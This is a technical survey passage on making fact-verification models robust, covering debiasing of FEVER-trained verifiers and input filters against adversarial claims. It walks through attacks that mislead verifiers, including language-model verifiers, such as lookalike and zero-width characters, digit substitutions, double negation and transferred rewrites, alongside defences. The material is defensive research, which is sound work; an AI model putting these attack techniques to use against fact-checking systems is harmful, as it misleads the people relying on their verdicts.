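minimise Σ over phrases of [ max over c of b(j, c) ] + λ‖α‖

During training, each example's loss is multiplied by a weight. The weights are chosen to minimize an objective with two terms. The first term falls as a phrase's most common verdict becomes less dominant among claims containing that phrase, and the second keeps the weights small. Reweighting reduced the share of "refuted" among claims with "did not" from 83% to 35%, close to an even split between three verdicts.

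Suppose 83 of 100 claims containing "did not" are refuted. If the weights were adjusted for this phrase alone, reducing the refuted claims' share to a third would require giving each of the other 17 claims almost ten times its normal weight. The model would then depend heavily on those 17 claims, including any that are mislabeled.

Reweighting raised BERT's accuracy on the new pairs by 3.3 percentage points, to 61.6%, and lowered it on FEVER's development pairs from 86.2% to 84.6%. ESIM gained 3.4 points on the new pairs and lost 4.8 on the development pairs. Some loss on ordinary FEVER claims is expected because the shortcut gives the right answer for many of them.

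#### Product of experts, worked by hand

Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, replaced the list of phrases with a second model that sees only the claim. During training, they multiply its probabilities by those of the main model:

p(combined, y) = p(claim-only, y) × p(main, y) / Σ over verdicts k of [ p(claim-only, k) × p(main, k) ]

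This method, called product of experts, uses the loss −log p(combined, y*), where y* is the correct verdict. After training, the defender discards the claim-only model and uses the main model alone.

Take a refuted claim that contains "did not", and assume only two verdicts are possible. The main model gives the correct verdict a probability of 0.6, and the claim-only model gives it 0.9. The combined probability is

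(0.9 × 0.6) / (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4) = 0.54 / 0.58 = 0.93

The main model alone would have a loss of −ln 0.6 = 0.51, while the combined loss is −ln 0.93 = 0.07. The correction to the main model's score is proportional to 1 minus the probability of the correct label, so it shrinks from 0.40 to 0.07. The main model learns little from this example because the claim-only model already predicts its label.

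For a claim that contains "did not" but is supported, the main model again gives the correct verdict a probability of 0.6, but the claim-only model gives it only 0.1. The combined probability is 0.06 / 0.42 = 0.14, so the correction grows from 0.40 to 0.86. This exception now has about 12 times as much influence as the typical example, whereas ordinary training would have weighted the two equally.

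#### Debiased focal loss

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues also tried a more direct method, which multiplies the main model's loss by a factor that depends on the claim-only model:

Loss = −(1 − p(claim-only, y*))^γ · log p(main, y*)

They set γ to 2. In the example above, the factor is 0.1² = 0.01 for the typical claim and 0.9² = 0.81 for the exception, so the exception gets 81 times the weight. When γ is 0, the formula becomes the ordinary loss.

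On FEVER-Symmetric, product of experts raised BERT's accuracy by 9.8 points, from 56.5% to 66.3%, and debiased focal loss raised it by 7.5 points, to 64.0%. Accuracy on ordinary development claims rose from 86.0% to 86.5% with product of experts but fell to 83.1% with debiased focal loss, perhaps because it gives so many examples almost no weight. Lee, Won and colleagues (2021) repeated the comparison with five random starts in *CrossAug* and measured gains of 6.5 points for product of experts and 3.1 for reweighting.

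Both loss-based methods work only if the defender knows that the shortcut lies in the claim. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) drops this requirement by using a small, weak model in place of the claim-only model, on the assumption that weak models pick up shortcuts most readily. Accuracy on FEVER-Symmetric rose from 55.1% to 60.0%, but it varied widely between runs, and accuracy on ordinary claims fell from 85.6% to 82.0%.

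These methods also may not remove the shortcut from the model. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) argues that they can make the shortcut easier to detect in the model's internal representations. A model that scores better on balanced pairs may therefore rely less on the shortcut for its verdict but still encode it.

### Adding pairs that differ in one fact

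A defender can add training examples in which the shortcut fails, rather than change the loss. Lee and colleagues' CrossAug does this automatically. In one example, the evidence supports the claim that the film *Little Miss Sunshine* took over 30 days to shoot.

1. A language model rewrites the claim so that the evidence refutes it, replacing "over 30 days" with "less than 10 days".
2. A program looks for the replaced words in the evidence and makes the same substitution there.
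3. Crossing the two claims with the two evidence sentences gives four pairs, two supported and two refuted.

If the rewriting changed more than three words, the program skips the second step, because longer substitutions often produce nonsense.

Adding both new claims and pairs with altered evidence to the training data raised BERT's accuracy on FEVER-Symmetric from 58.8% to 68.9%, while its accuracy on ordinary claims fell by less than a point. Adding only the new claims raised FEVER-Symmetric accuracy by 2.2 points, and adding only the pairs with altered evidence raised it by 8.3. The altered evidence probably helps more because the same claim then appears with both verdicts, so the claim alone can't predict either. Some of the gain may also come from the added examples having the same four-way structure as the test.

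Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021), in *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*, took most of the claim-evidence pairs in their VitaminC dataset from real changes to Wikipedia. Annotators examined 304,671 revised sentences and found that 107,056 of the revisions changed a fact. Other annotators then wrote claims that one version supports and the other refutes. In one case, an edit raised the sales of Toyota's Prius cars from 4.7 million to 5.264 million. The old sentence refutes the claim that Toyota sold more than 5 million, and the new one supports it. The claim writers avoided copying exact phrases where they could, so that overlap between claim and evidence would not become a new shortcut. VitaminC also includes 163,180 invented pairs of the FEVER-Symmetric kind.

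The first test checked whether a model changed its verdict when the evidence changed. A small ALBERT model did so for 56% of claims when trained on FEVER alone and 86% when trained on both FEVER and VitaminC. The table shows results for a larger ALBERT model. The Adversarial set contains claims that teams in the FEVER 2.0 competition wrote to make FEVER-trained models fail.

| Training data | Ordinary FEVER | Symmetric | Adversarial |
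|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 96.5% | 87.1% | 72.6% |
| FEVER and MNLI | 96.8% | 89.8% | 70.0% |
| FEVER and VitaminC | 96.1% | 94.8% | 80.9% |

Adding MNLI, a large dataset for general inference between sentences, did not help on the Adversarial set, so the VitaminC gain isn't just a result of having more data. In a separate test with the training set fixed at 100,000 examples, accuracy on both difficult sets rose as the share of VitaminC examples increased.

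Swapping one phrase is harder when a claim's verdict depends on several sentences, because they must all stay consistent. *EXPLAIN, EDIT, GENERATE* (2023) adapts the approach to such claims by editing the evidence and generating a new claim to match.

#### When the evidence is missing

Contrastive pairs train a verifier to change its verdict when the evidence is changed to mean the opposite. *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence* (2022), by Atanasova and colleagues, deals with evidence that lacks the decisive part. Liu and colleagues report a gain of up to 16.83 points for it, but this isn't comparable with the accuracy gains on FEVER-Symmetric because it is in macro-F1, the unweighted average of the classes' F1 scores, and concerns only whether the evidence is sufficient. Models were best at detecting missing dates and worst at detecting missing adverbial phrases, such as those describing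 how or where something happened.

### Subtracting the claim-only verdict

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Debiasing for Fact Verification*, leave the main model's training alone and correct its output afterwards. Their method, CLEVER, trains one model on claims with evidence and another on claims alone. To judge a new claim, it computes

output(final) = output(claim and evidence) − output(claim only)

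In one example, the claim and the evidence each list four US states as allowing electrocution, but one lists Idaho where the other lists Virginia. The first model, which sees the evidence, still gives "supported" a probability of 0.89. The claim-only model gives it 0.98. Subtracting the claim-only model's probabilities from the first model's leaves −0.09 for "supported" and +0.09 for "refuted", so the final verdict is correctly "refuted".

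With two verdicts, this rule returns "supported" only if the evidence raised the probability of "supported". It can detect a conflict that lowered the main model's probability of "supported" but not enough to change its verdict. But if a true claim scores 0.98 by itself and 0.97 with good evidence, the rule rejects it. Xu and colleagues found a related problem, which is that subtraction removes useful information when a claim contains no obvious shortcut. They describe a coefficient that controls how much to subtract, and a smaller value would reduce this risk.

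CLEVER raised BERT's accuracy from 72.1% to 84.7% on FEVER-Symmetric and from 61.9% to 68.3% on the Adversarial set. Liu and colleagues report the gain on the Adversarial set as around 10 points, but it is 6.4 points. The 10.35% in the original study is the relative improvement.

A third result, a rise from 78.1% to 90.2% on a set called Hard, is weaker evidence. Hard contains only claims that a claim-only model gets wrong, so subtracting such a model's output usually pushes the verdict in the right direction. On ordinary FEVER claims, which the main comparison leaves out, the claim-only model is often right, and subtracting its output then pushes the verdict in the wrong direction.

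#### Causal methods

Xu and colleagues describe the subtraction in causal terms, as removing the claim's direct effect on the verdict. Two related methods, CICR and Causal Walk, try to correct for a confounder, which is a common cause of two things that makes them appear linked. Here, annotators' writing habits influence both the wording of a claim and its verdict. If the confounder z could be measured, the effect of input x on verdict y would be

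P(y | do(x)) = Σ over z of P(y | x, z) P(z)

The expression do(x) means that x is set from outside, which breaks its link to the annotators' habits. According to *Causal Walk* (2024), CICR combines an approximation of this intervention with a counterfactual step like CLEVER's.

Causal Walk deals with claims that need several pieces of evidence. It uses front-door adjustment, which does not require anyone to measure the confounder but does need an intermediate step m between input and verdict. In this case m is the path of reasoning through the evidence:

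P(y | do(x)) = Σ over m of P(m | x) × Σ over x′ of P(y | m, x′) P(x′)

The inner sum averages over other inputs x′, so the wording of any one claim has less influence. Liu and colleagues report that CICR beat product of experts by 3.76 points on FEVER-Symmetric. Causal Walk beat CICR by over 4.97 points on a balanced version of PolitiHop, a dataset of political claims.

### Language models that already know the answer

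Most of these results are for BERT-sized classifiers from 2019 to 2023. A large language model that has not been fine-tuned on FEVER should be less likely to link "did not" with "refuted", but it may still ignore the evidence and answer from memory. In *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, Bakke and Heggelund (2025) asked Llama 3.1 to judge claims without any evidence, and it answered "not enough evidence" for nearly half of them and gave a verdict on the rest. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) also finds that language models can judge many claims from memory.

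If a claim-only language model is right because it has learned the facts, product of experts will reduce the weight of well-known facts along with that of shortcuts. Learned facts can also affect results on FEVER-Symmetric, which contains invented evidence that contradicts the real world. A language model might reject the sentence describing Telemundo as English-language because it contradicts what the model has learned, and the test would count this as the same error as relying on "did not". Liu and colleagues list testing language models on such claim-evidence pairs as future work.

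The best recent evidence on contrastive training comes from Aarnes and Setty, whose model became much worse at spotting wrong numbers after ordinary fine-tuning. They also tested Qwen3-8B on 5,227 pairs from VitaminC that share a claim and differ only in a number in the evidence. A model gets credit for a pair only if it judges both versions correctly. The last column gives accuracy on their main test set of real numerical claims and altered versions.

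| Fine-tuning data | Both versions correct | Accuracy on original and altered claims |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | Not reported |
| Original and altered claims | 54.5% | 97.5% |
| VitaminC | 96.6% | 80.9% |
| Both | 97.2% | 98.2% |

Adversarial training on altered claims apparently taught the model a new shortcut. The model accepted "$24.9 million" as support for the claim that a film grossed more than $25 million, so it seems to have learned to check whether two numbers were close. That check was enough for the altered claims because their wrong numbers usually differed more clearly from the evidence. Training on VitaminC corrected this error, and combining both datasets gave the best result on both tests.

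So contrastive data can still help a language-model verifier, at least when the claims involve numbers and the verifier has the correct evidence. There is less evidence for the other remedies. *Causal Prompting* (2024) applies front-door adjustment to language models through the prompt, using the model's written reasoning as the intermediate step, and includes a prompt for fact verification.

### Do the gains carry over to transferred attacks?

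FEVER-Symmetric doesn't test transfer, because its pairs were written to balance the data, without using a surrogate's errors as a guide. The Adversarial set is somewhat closer to a transfer test, since it was intended to break other FEVER-trained models. Two studies tested several remedies on both sets with the same BERT model. Lee and colleagues trained it on all three verdicts, while Xu and colleagues left out "not enough information".

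| Method | Symmetric, three verdicts | Symmetric, two verdicts | Adversarial, three verdicts | Adversarial, two verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 58.8% | 72.1% | 49.7% | 61.9% |
| Reweighting | 61.9% | 73.4% | 49.9% | 64.5% |
| Product of experts | 65.3% | 76.4% | 51.1% | 67.2% |
| CrossAug | 68.9% | 78.9% | 51.8% | 61.7% |
| CLEVER | Not tested | 84.7% | Not tested | 68.3% |

Training on two verdicts probably explains much of the difference in starting accuracy, because the model can no longer wrongly answer "not enough information". FEVER-Symmetric also has two versions, and *Mind the Trade-off* (2020) uses both, so a gain should be measured only against the baseline from the same study.

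A method's gain on balanced pairs does not reliably predict its gain on adversarial claims. In the first study, CrossAug gained 10.1 points on FEVER-Symmetric but only 2.1 on the Adversarial set. In the second, it scored slightly lower on the Adversarial set than a model trained without debiasing. For comparison, Lee and colleagues simply paraphrased the training claims. This barely changed the score on FEVER-Symmetric but raised it by 2.9 points on the Adversarial set, more than any debiasing method they tried.

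The closest thing to a transfer test is a small experiment in the VitaminC study. Schuster and colleagues tested their ALBERT models on 186 claims containing trigger words that Atanasova and colleagues had found using a RoBERTa verifier trained on FEVER.

| Training data | Smaller ALBERT | Larger ALBERT |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 3.3% | 32.8% |
| MNLI | 68.8% | 72.6% |
| VitaminC | 86.7% | 67.2% |
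| FEVER and VitaminC | 72.0% | 65.6% |

Models trained only on FEVER did far worse than all the others, including those trained only on MNLI, which has no fact-verification claims. This is consistent with the triggers exploiting a shortcut that RoBERTa and ALBERT both learned from FEVER. Adding VitaminC removed much of the weakness, even with FEVER still in the training data.

The result is suggestive but far from conclusive. Schuster and colleagues warn that scores on so few claims vary a lot. Differences in overall accuracy could also reflect how readily each model gives a particular verdict rather than how well it resists triggers. Calculating a transfer rate would require each model's verdicts on the original claims and a record of which altered claims misled RoBERTa.

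A larger experiment could test the link directly. The defender would use FEVER to train a RoBERTa surrogate and two versions of a BERT target, one ordinary and one debiased, each from several random starts. The defender would then craft claim attacks on the surrogate and keep the valid ones whose original claims all the models classified correctly. A separate claim-only model would divide these attacks into two groups by whether the rewording changes its prediction. If the prediction changes, the attack probably exploits a shortcut.

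If shared shortcuts cause transfer, debiasing should lower the transfer rate mainly in the group where the claim-only verdict changed. A similar drop in both groups would point to a more general improvement, and no drop in either would mean that gains on FEVER-Symmetric are weak evidence about transfer. Repeating the test with a surrogate trained on different data would show how much the result depends on the surrogate and target both being trained on FEVER. The defender should also try a debiased surrogate, since debiased models may share their remaining weaknesses, and test both targets on planted evidence, which may be more likely to mislead a debiased verifier.

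## Filtering the claim before the model reads it

An input filter cleans, rewrites or rejects the claim before it reaches the verifier. Unlike training, it doesn't change the verifier, so it also works with a rented language model that the defender can't retrain. A system would normally run the filters that need the least compute first. It would clean up the characters, correct the spelling, reject text that looks too improbable, have a language model restate the claim, and finally take a vote over several altered copies.

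Researchers do not appear to have tested any of these filters against transferred attacks on a fact-verification model. Most of the measured gains come from other text tasks, so it helps to know first how much these edits harm verifiers.

### What small edits do to verifiers

Mamta and Cocarascu (2025), in *FACTEVAL*, applied 16 kinds of small edit to about 10,000 FEVER claims and left the evidence unchanged. They randomly chose which words and characters to edit, without using a model, so an attacker with a surrogate model could probably do more damage.

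The table shows the accuracy of a fine-tuned BERT and two 7-billion-parameter language models, Mistral and Gemma. Mistral's prompt contained two labelled examples of each verdict, and Gemma's contained none. The last two rows use the heavier of two settings.

| Edit to the claim | BERT | Mistral | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.0% | 83.8% | 77.4% |
| Synonyms for adjectives | 81.4% | 81.2% | 74.3% |
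| One character deleted | 75.5% | 78.2% | 72.9% |
| Neighbouring characters swapped | 71.9% | 74.6% | 70.4% |
| Word order jumbled | 73.2% | 59.9% | 65.0% |
| Lookalike characters | 70.9% | 69.7% | 66.7% |
| Digits and symbols for letters | 48.7% | 43.0% | 50.9% |

BERT scores highest on the unedited claims but loses more points than the language models under most of the milder edits. Some of its losses are suspiciously large. Spelling out numbers lowered its score by 12.4 points, about as much as the synonyms did, even though many FEVER claims contain no number. Several of the published examples also differ from the originals in capitalisation or spacing, which may account for part of the loss.

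A few edits also change which verdict is correct. In one claim about the release of *No Way Out*, swapping two digits turned 1997 into 1979, but the label stayed "supported". Gemma answered "refuted", which is correct for 1979, but the benchmark counts it as an error. No filter could repair this claim, because nothing in "1979" shows that the writer meant another year.

Such edits are less effective against systems that search the web. When Ou and colleagues tried four of the FACTEVAL edits on three of these systems, lookalike characters succeeded on only 6.7% to 8.5% of claims. Their own whole-sentence rewrites succeeded far more often, and a character filter would pass all of them unchanged. The filter would also miss many other attacks. Of the 38 claim attacks that Liu and colleagues reviewed, 16 generate whole sentences. Some of the other 22 use correctly spelled words, such as one that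 replaces "Harvard University" with "university".

Character filters are still worth having because attackers can use a model's outputs to choose which lookalike characters to insert. These do far more damage than lookalikes chosen at random, as they did to BERT in the InCrediblAE competition.

### Cleaning up the characters

Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, treats the Latin "e" and the Cyrillic letter that looks the same as different characters. It also contains invisible ones, such as the zero-width space. Mady, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DeBERTa-ConPara*, remove both in five steps:

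1. Replace lookalikes with ordinary Latin letters, using a table that covers Cyrillic, Greek, full-width and stylised characters.
2. Convert curly quotation marks, long dashes and fractions to plain equivalents.
3. Separate accented letters into letter and accent, and drop the accent.
4. Delete invisible formatting characters.
5. Collapse repeated spaces.

An attacker might write "Telemundo is an English-language television network" with a Cyrillic "e" in "Telemundo" and a zero-width space inside "English". The first step restores the "e" and the fourth removes the space, so the verifier receives the original claim. The first step is necessary because standard Unicode normalisation, which handles accents and full-width letters, leaves Cyrillic letters unchanged.

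Mady and colleagues measured the gain from cleaning on a different task, detecting text written by AI. They set the detector to raise a false alarm on 1% of human-written texts. Without cleaning, it found 11.1% of AI-written texts that contained lookalike characters and 1.1% of those with zero-width spaces. With cleaning, it found 97.0% of both. It also found 97.0% of unaltered AI text, down slightly from 97.2% without cleaning. Cleaning brought no such gain on the benchmark's other ten kinds of attack.

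Cleaning the training data as well as the detector's input lowered the share of AI texts it found across all attacks from 96.6% to 94.5%. It also turned many altered texts back into copies of their originals, and removing the duplicates eliminated 35.4% of a sample from one benchmark, including all examples of three attacks. A defender who combines this filter with adversarial training should therefore probably leave the altered claims in the training set as they are.

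In fact-checking, filtering can damage honest claims in ways that an English AI-text benchmark would hardly show. Dropping accents can merge two different names. A table that maps Greek letters to Latin ones turns the protein name "TNF-α" into "TNF-a", and the retriever may then miss the right paper. Deleting all invisible characters alters correctly written Persian, which uses one of them inside words.

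The defender can limit the damage by cleaning the document index in the same way, so that claim and evidence still match. Alternatively, the defender can replace lookalikes only in words that mix alphabets, but this misses words written entirely in lookalikes. The table also has to cover many alphabets. One altered claim in FACTEVAL replaces an "n" in "Annie" with an Armenian letter, and a table limited to Cyrillic, Greek and Latin variants would miss it.

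Unicode cleaning misses the most damaging edit in FACTEVAL, because text such as "5candal is a M3xican band" contains only ordinary keyboard characters. A rule that turned every 3 into an "e" would corrupt dates and quantities. Restricting the rule to words that mix letters and digits would protect "2013" but still damage names such as "G20" or "U2".

Training can close part of this gap. When Mamta and Cocarascu retrained BERT on altered claims, the success rate of the heavier digit-and-symbol edit fell from 48% to 17%. The success rate of character swaps stayed at about 23.5%, so a spelling filter is more useful against swaps.

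### Correcting the spelling

A simple spelling corrector looks up each word in a vocabulary. If the word is missing, the corrector searches for listed words within a set number of single-character edits and substitutes the closest one, provided no other word is equally close. It would change "Telemundo is an English-langauge televsion network" to "Telemundo is an English-language television network", as long as "Telemundo" is in the vocabulary or no listed word is close to it.

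That condition matters because claims often contain names. *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a study of attacks on robot commands, describes a corrector that changes "put the pan on the tray" to "put the pen on the tray" because its vocabulary contains "pen" but not "pan", so the robot picks up the wrong object. In fact-checking, a corrector could similarly replace an obscure politician's surname with a famous one that differs by a letter, and the verifier would return a verdict on the wrong person. That verdict may be correct for the altered claim, which makes the mistake hard to notice.

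Correction can also fail to remove the attack. In the robot study's example, "st@ove" survives if the corrector splits it at the symbol and finds no unique match for the pieces. FACTEVAL changes "Ares is a Senator" to "aers si a senator". A corrector might replace "aers" with "ears" or "acres" as easily as with "Ares", especially since the edit also removed the capital letter.

Adding the titles in the evidence collection to the vocabulary would protect many names, but a larger vocabulary also gives each misspelling more candidate corrections. A safer design leaves capitalised words alone and passes the candidates to the retriever as extra search terms, so the verifier still receives the user's original wording.

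Apparently no one has measured how much spelling correction helps a fact-verification model. FACTEVAL's results suggest that perfectly correcting every random character swap would restore at most 9.2 points of Mistral's accuracy and 22.1 points of BERT's, and somewhat less if some swaps changed the correct verdict.

### Rejecting improbable text

Instead of repairing a claim, a filter can measure how strange it looks. A language model assigns a probability to each token, or piece of text, given the tokens before it. Perplexity turns these probabilities into one number for a claim of n tokens:

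perplexity(c) = exp[ −(1/n) Σ log p(token i | earlier tokens) ]

If every token has a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity is 50. The defender calculates the perplexity of each claim in a large set of honest claims, picks a threshold and rejects any new claim that exceeds it. Setting the threshold so that 5% of the honest claims exceed it keeps the false alarm rate at about 5%, provided that later honest claims resemble that set.

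A claim of ten tokens, each with a probability of 1 in 50, has a perplexity of 50. If an attacker corrupts a word so that one token's probability drops to 1 in 100,000, the perplexity rises to 107. A heavily altered claim such as "T3lemund0 is an Engl1sh-languag3 t3l3vision n3twork" would have a much higher perplexity, and the filter would probably reject it.

A rare surname can cause the same rise from 50 to 107 in a non-adversarial claim. Short claims are especially prone to this because one unusual token makes up a large part of the average. The filter may also reject false claims more often than true ones. For example, "Trouble with the Curve is a cat", a FEVER claim about a film, is improbable English because it is absurd, but a fact-checking system should be able to refute it.

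Fluent attacks need not raise perplexity much. "It is not untrue that Telemundo is an English-language television network" is clumsy, but it uses common words in a normal order. Single-word attacks can be just as inconspicuous. *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion, 2023) describes an attack on a propaganda detector that replaced "Despite" with "Given" at the start of a sentence. The detector went from 95% certain that the sentence was propaganda to leaning slightly towards non-propaganda. The new sentence reads as naturally as the old one, and neither a character filter nor a spelling corrector would change it.

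Cen and colleagues measured how far rewriting by language models shifts the perplexity of FEVER claims. In their tests with a Llama verifier, the average shift ranged from 78 to 154, depending on the attack and the model that wrote it. These are absolute differences, so even a large one does not show whether the rewrite became more or less probable. A fluent, longer rewrite of a terse claim could well have lower perplexity than the original. To test the filter, a defender would need the full perplexity distributions for honest and altered claims, and the share of successful attacks above the threshold.

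### Restating the claim

A language model can rewrite the claim in a plain, standard form, which fact-checking researchers call claim normalisation. *From Chaos to Clarity* (2023) introduced the method for social media posts. One post in that study rants about masks and says that everything on television is fake. Its reference version keeps only the claim that George Floyd and COVID-19 "never existed", which a verifier can check.

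As a defence, restating would work in three steps:

1. A language model receives the claim, without any evidence, and writes it as one direct sentence with the same names, dates, quantities and negations.
2. A separate check compares these details and tests whether the old and new sentences imply each other.
3. If the check fails, the system keeps the original or sends it to a person.

For the double-negative version of the Telemundo claim, the first step should produce "Telemundo is an English-language television network". This removes the awkward grammar that might have confused the verifier, along with any typos or digits used as letters. It is the only filter so far that could undo the rewrites by Ou and colleagues. They recommend a similar check on how the system interprets the claim and what it searches for, but did not test it.

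#### The measured gain

The closest measurement comes from Magomere, La Malfa and colleagues (2025), in *When Claims Evolve*. They edited tweets the way social media users do, had GPT-4o restate them, and searched for an existing fact-check that matched each claim, using a small embedding model, which compares texts as vectors. This is a retrieval task and does not involve a verdict.

The scores below are mean average precision over the top 20 results. A score of 1 means that the right fact-checks always came first.

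| Edit | Edited claim | Edited, then restated | Original claim | Original, then restated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos and slang | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Added negation | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Names replaced | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

Restating removed nearly all of the loss from the edits and did no visible harm to original claims. It also raised the score from 0.53 to 0.58 on a separate set of unfamiliar claims. But the benefit depended on the search model. NV-Embed-v2, a much larger embedding model, already scored 0.98 on claims with typos, and restating lowered this to 0.97. With a fine-tuned version of the small model, restating lowered the score on one set of original claims from 0.90 to 0.85. A defender with a strong search model may gain little from restating claims that contain ordinary user edits.

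These results don't show whether restating a claim reverses its meaning, which is the main danger, because a claim and its opposite match the same fact-check. Magomere and colleagues count "Covid-19 is not as deadly as the seasonal flu" as a valid edit of the claim that it is only as deadly as the flu. If GPT-4o dropped the "not" while restating the edited claim, the retrieval score might even improve, but a verifier could return the wrong verdict. Magomere and colleagues also didn't optimise their edits against a surrogate model, so the edits are not adversarial.

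#### Why paraphrasing is risky here

In fact verification, a paraphrase that loses a detail can change the correct label, because the claim may be entirely about that detail, such as the year a film was released. In most other text classification, losing a detail usually leaves the label intact. A film review remains negative even if the paraphrase gets the release year wrong.

A defender's paraphraser could accidentally correct a false claim, as Mistral-7B did in an attack example from Cen and colleagues. The original claim was that *Reign Over Me* is an American film made in 2010, whereas the evidence gives 2007. The model was supposed to preserve the false date but changed it to 2007. A verifier would be right to support the new sentence, and the system would then pass the original false claim. Annotators found that 217 of 420 sampled rewrites by language models, just over half, did not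 properly preserve the original claim.

A defender should expect a lower error rate than that. Those models had instructions to mislead a verifier and could see the evidence, which makes it easy to introduce the true date. Withholding the evidence reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because a model can also "correct" a well-known fact from memory.

Indirect wording makes the task harder still. An attacker might replace "Telemundo" with "the Miami-based network owned by Comcast". To restate the claim directly, the filter must identify the network. If it overlooks "Miami-based" and writes "NBC", which Comcast also owns, it can turn a false claim into a true one. Keeping the description and letting the verifier search for the name would be safer, but would leave the attack in place.

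The separate check in step 2 can catch many such errors, but it may also reject good restatements. Magomere and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge whether edited claims were still valid. In their human evaluation, every edit it accepted was valid, but it accepted only 55.7% of the valid edits. A check with the same error rates would let no damaged restatement through and would discard 44% of the good ones. This is tolerable if the system falls back on the original claim, but the attack then remains in nearly half the claims that restating could have repaired.

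### Voting over altered copies

The filters above try to recover the original claim. Randomised smoothing instead makes many random variations of whatever arrives, runs the verifier on each and returns the most common verdict. In the notation of *CluCERT* (2025), with f as the ordinary classifier and T(w) as a random variation of the text w, the smoothed classifier is

g(w) = the class c with the highest probability that f(T(w)) = c

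*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) creates the variations by swapping in random synonyms. Suppose a verifier correctly refutes the Telemundo claim when the claim uses "network", "broadcaster" or "station", but accepts it with "channel". An attacker who finds this weakness on a surrogate submits the "channel" version. If the system replaces that word with one of the four at random, about three quarters of the copies lead to "refuted", and the vote is correct. The attacker's choice among these four words makes no difference, because the system draws from the same four whichever one it receives.

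#### What the certificate guarantees

Smoothing can also provide a certificate, a proof that no change within a stated set can alter the prediction on a given input (*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, 2026). The proof covers any attack that stays within the set, including transferred attacks.

The proof is easiest to follow when the variations hide words rather than replace them. *RobustMask* (2025) applies this to document ranking. It observes that hiding many words at random usually hides some of the few words an attacker has changed.

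Suppose the system hides each word of the claim independently with probability m, and the attacker has replaced r words. With probability m^r, all the replaced words are hidden, and the copy is the same as one made from the original claim. Only in the remaining cases can the attack affect the vote. If p is the share of copies that give a certain verdict, then

p(altered claim) ≥ p(original claim) − (1 − m^r)

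The verdict keeps its majority if the right-hand side is above one half, which means

p(original claim) > 1.5 − m^r

With 90% of words hidden, a verdict is safe against one replaced word if it gets more than 60% of the votes, against two if it gets more than 69%, and against three if it gets more than 77%. With 70% hidden, it needs more than 80% to be safe against one replaced word, and even a unanimous vote is not enough for two. *CERT-ED* (2024) deletes words or word pieces instead of hiding them, which extends the guarantee to attacks that insert or remove text.

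#### Why short claims are a problem

Researchers have mostly tested these certificates on longer texts. Ye and colleagues used film and product reviews, where a reader can often recognise a negative opinion from a fraction of the words. The Telemundo claim has six words, counting "English-language" as one. With 90% of the words hidden, 53% of the copies are completely blank.

Even with 70% of the claim hidden, a copy of it retains both "Telemundo" and "English-language" only 9% of the time. A careful verifier can refute those copies and should answer "not enough information" to the other 91%. "Not enough information" then receives more than the required 80% of the vote, so the system certifies a wrong verdict. The certificate is still mathematically correct because it guarantees only that the verdict will not change.

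A guarantee against every one-word change is undesirable for claims in any case, since a change from "English" to "Spanish" should reverse the verdict.

Synonym-based smoothing avoids this conflict if the synonym list is good, because it covers only changes that should preserve the claim's meaning. It offers no guarantee against double negation, added background or synonyms missing from the list. A careless entry, such as "British" for "English", would make the system vote over copies that state a different claim.

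The certificate also takes a lot of computation. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) puts the usual requirement at tens or hundreds of thousands of copies per input. At a tenth of a second each, 10,000 copies would take about 17 minutes, but the 2025 AVeriTeC competition allowed one minute per claim. The system needs so many copies because it can only estimate the true share of votes. If 90 of 100 copies lead to "refuted", the true share could plausibly be as low as 84%.

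A defender who doesn't need a proof of robustness could run the model on ten or twenty copies of the claim, each with some words replaced by synonyms, and take a vote over the verdicts. This might still weaken an attack that depends on one word, but the benefit for claim verification would have to be measured.

### Rejecting, repairing or asking a person

When a filter flags a claim, the system can refuse to check it, repair it or send it to a human reviewer. The right choice depends heavily on how rare attacks are. If 1% of 10,000 claims are attacks, a filter that catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 5% of honest claims will flag 90 attacks and 495 honest claims.

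| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked claims | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Honest claims | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms, or 15%, are genuine. That share would rise to two thirds if 10% of claims were attacks and fall below 2% if only 0.1% were. At the original 1%, the defender would have to cut the false alarm rate from 5% to about 0.9% for half of the alarms to be genuine. A filter's 90% catch rate is therefore hard to judge without its false alarm rate on honest claims.

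Rejecting every flagged claim is hard to justify on these numbers, partly because many attacks fail anyway. If 20% of attacked claims would have misled the verifier, close to the rate that Ou and colleagues measured on the HiSS system, rejecting the 90 attacked claims prevents about 18 wrong verdicts. If the verifier is right on 78% of honest claims, rejecting the 495 honest ones loses about 386 correct verdicts. Rejection may also help an attacker who wants a false post to circulate without a warning label, because the post goes unchecked.

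**Repairing** a claim does less harm when the repair is accurate. Suppose restating neutralises every attack it touches. If the system restates only flagged claims, it prevents the same 18 errors and does more good than harm as long as it makes the verdict wrong on fewer than 18 of the 495 honest claims flagged, or 3.6%. If it restates all 10,000 claims, it prevents 20 errors, but the limit drops to 20 of the 9,900 honest claims, or 0.2%. Removing zero-width spaces from English text should easily stay under that limit. A language model that occasionally changes a date may not, so it makes sense to clean characters in every claim and restate only suspicious ones.

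**Human review** is the most reliable option for claims whose meaning is in doubt. Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion note that platforms already use classifiers as a first filter before human judgement. At the pace set for the InCrediblAE annotators, one person would need nearly six hours to review 585 claims. Those annotators could compare each altered text with its original, but a reviewer of incoming posts can't, and checking the facts as well would take far longer.

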